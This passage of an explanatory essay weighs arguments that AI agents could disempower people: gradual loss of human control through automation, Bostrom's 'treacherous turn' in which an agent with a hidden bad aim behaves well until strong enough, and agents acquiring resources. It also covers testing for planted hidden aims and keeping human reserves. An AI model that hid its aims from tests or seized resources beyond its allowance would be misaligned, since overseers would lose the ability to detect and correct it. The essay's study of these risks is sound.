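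The most serious objection is that people would still have their votes and their property. Loyal and highly capable agents could also warn their principals and help them reach an agreement. Countries have solved similar problems before, as when they agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. The companies in the example could likewise sign a contract with a $1 million penalty for anyone who takes the step.

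Defenders reply that such agreements need institutions that still respond to people. Governments that live on oil revenue offer a partial precedent, because they depend less on taxes and many respond poorly to their citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil and remains a healthy one, which suggests that the order of events matters. If people secure their influence before institutions stop needing their work, they may well keep it. The argument is therefore much stronger as a warning about delay than as a prediction that people will lose control whatever they do.

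This route has no single moment of handover. A hospital that lets an agent plan its shifts can go back to planning them by hand next month, but a country where nobody has run the power grid by hand for 20 years can't do the same with its grid. The country may reach that point through hundreds of decisions that each looked easy to reverse.

### What would count against each argument

| Situation | What the resources go to | What would count against it |
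|---|---|---|
| Consistent agent with a wrong goal | Whatever raises its score, and the energy, equipment and protection it needs to keep doing so | Capable agents pass up easy chances to take resources, in tests known to catch agents with bad aims |
| Inconsistent preferences | Trades and conversions that cancel out, until the stock runs low or the preferences change | Agents keep circular preferences for years, while others try to exploit them, and lose little |
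| Many agents with local objectives | Competition, and whatever each organisation measures | People keep their influence and well-being in places where AI does most of the work |

Bostrom expects a dangerous system to behave well until it is strong enough that it no longer needs to, so good behaviour is hard to count as evidence against his argument. Danaher writes in the IEET summary that relying on such a "treacherous turn" has "significant epistemic costs". If neither good nor bad behaviour could count against the argument, we would have little reason to trust it.

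Developers can partly solve this problem by training some agents to have a hidden bad aim and checking how many of them the tests catch. Suppose we initially think there is a 20% chance that a new agent has such an aim, and the tests catch 95% of the deliberately trained agents without any false alarms. If the new agent passes, that chance falls to about 1.2%. If the tests catch only half of the deliberately trained agents, it falls to about 11%. An aim that arose by accident may be harder to detect than a planted one, so the true chances could be higher.

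Evidence about inconsistent agents is easier to collect, since researchers can offer an agent a series of trades and see how much money it has left. An agent that keeps its money may have become consistent, or it may be following a rule like Thornley's. Researchers can tell the two apart by adding a dollar to one of two options between which the agent has no preference. If the agent then chooses that option every time, it probably has no gap in its preferences between the two.

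Evidence on gradual disempowerment will come slowly, and from places that have already automated much of what they do. Income alone would be a poor measure, because Christiano expects the numbers people watch to look good. A better test is whether citizens can still make an unpopular change to an automated system, such as shutting down a profitable service.

A principal can reduce the danger by keeping back enough resources to start again. If an agent would double whatever it manages, keeping a tenth of the economy in human hands lowers total output from 2 units to 1.9, or by 5%. If the agent would multiply output by ten, the loss is 9%, so the temptation to hand over the rest grows with the agent's success. The agent must also be unable to take the reserve, not just forbidden to. In the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the agent acts without regard to which regions it is allowed to use.
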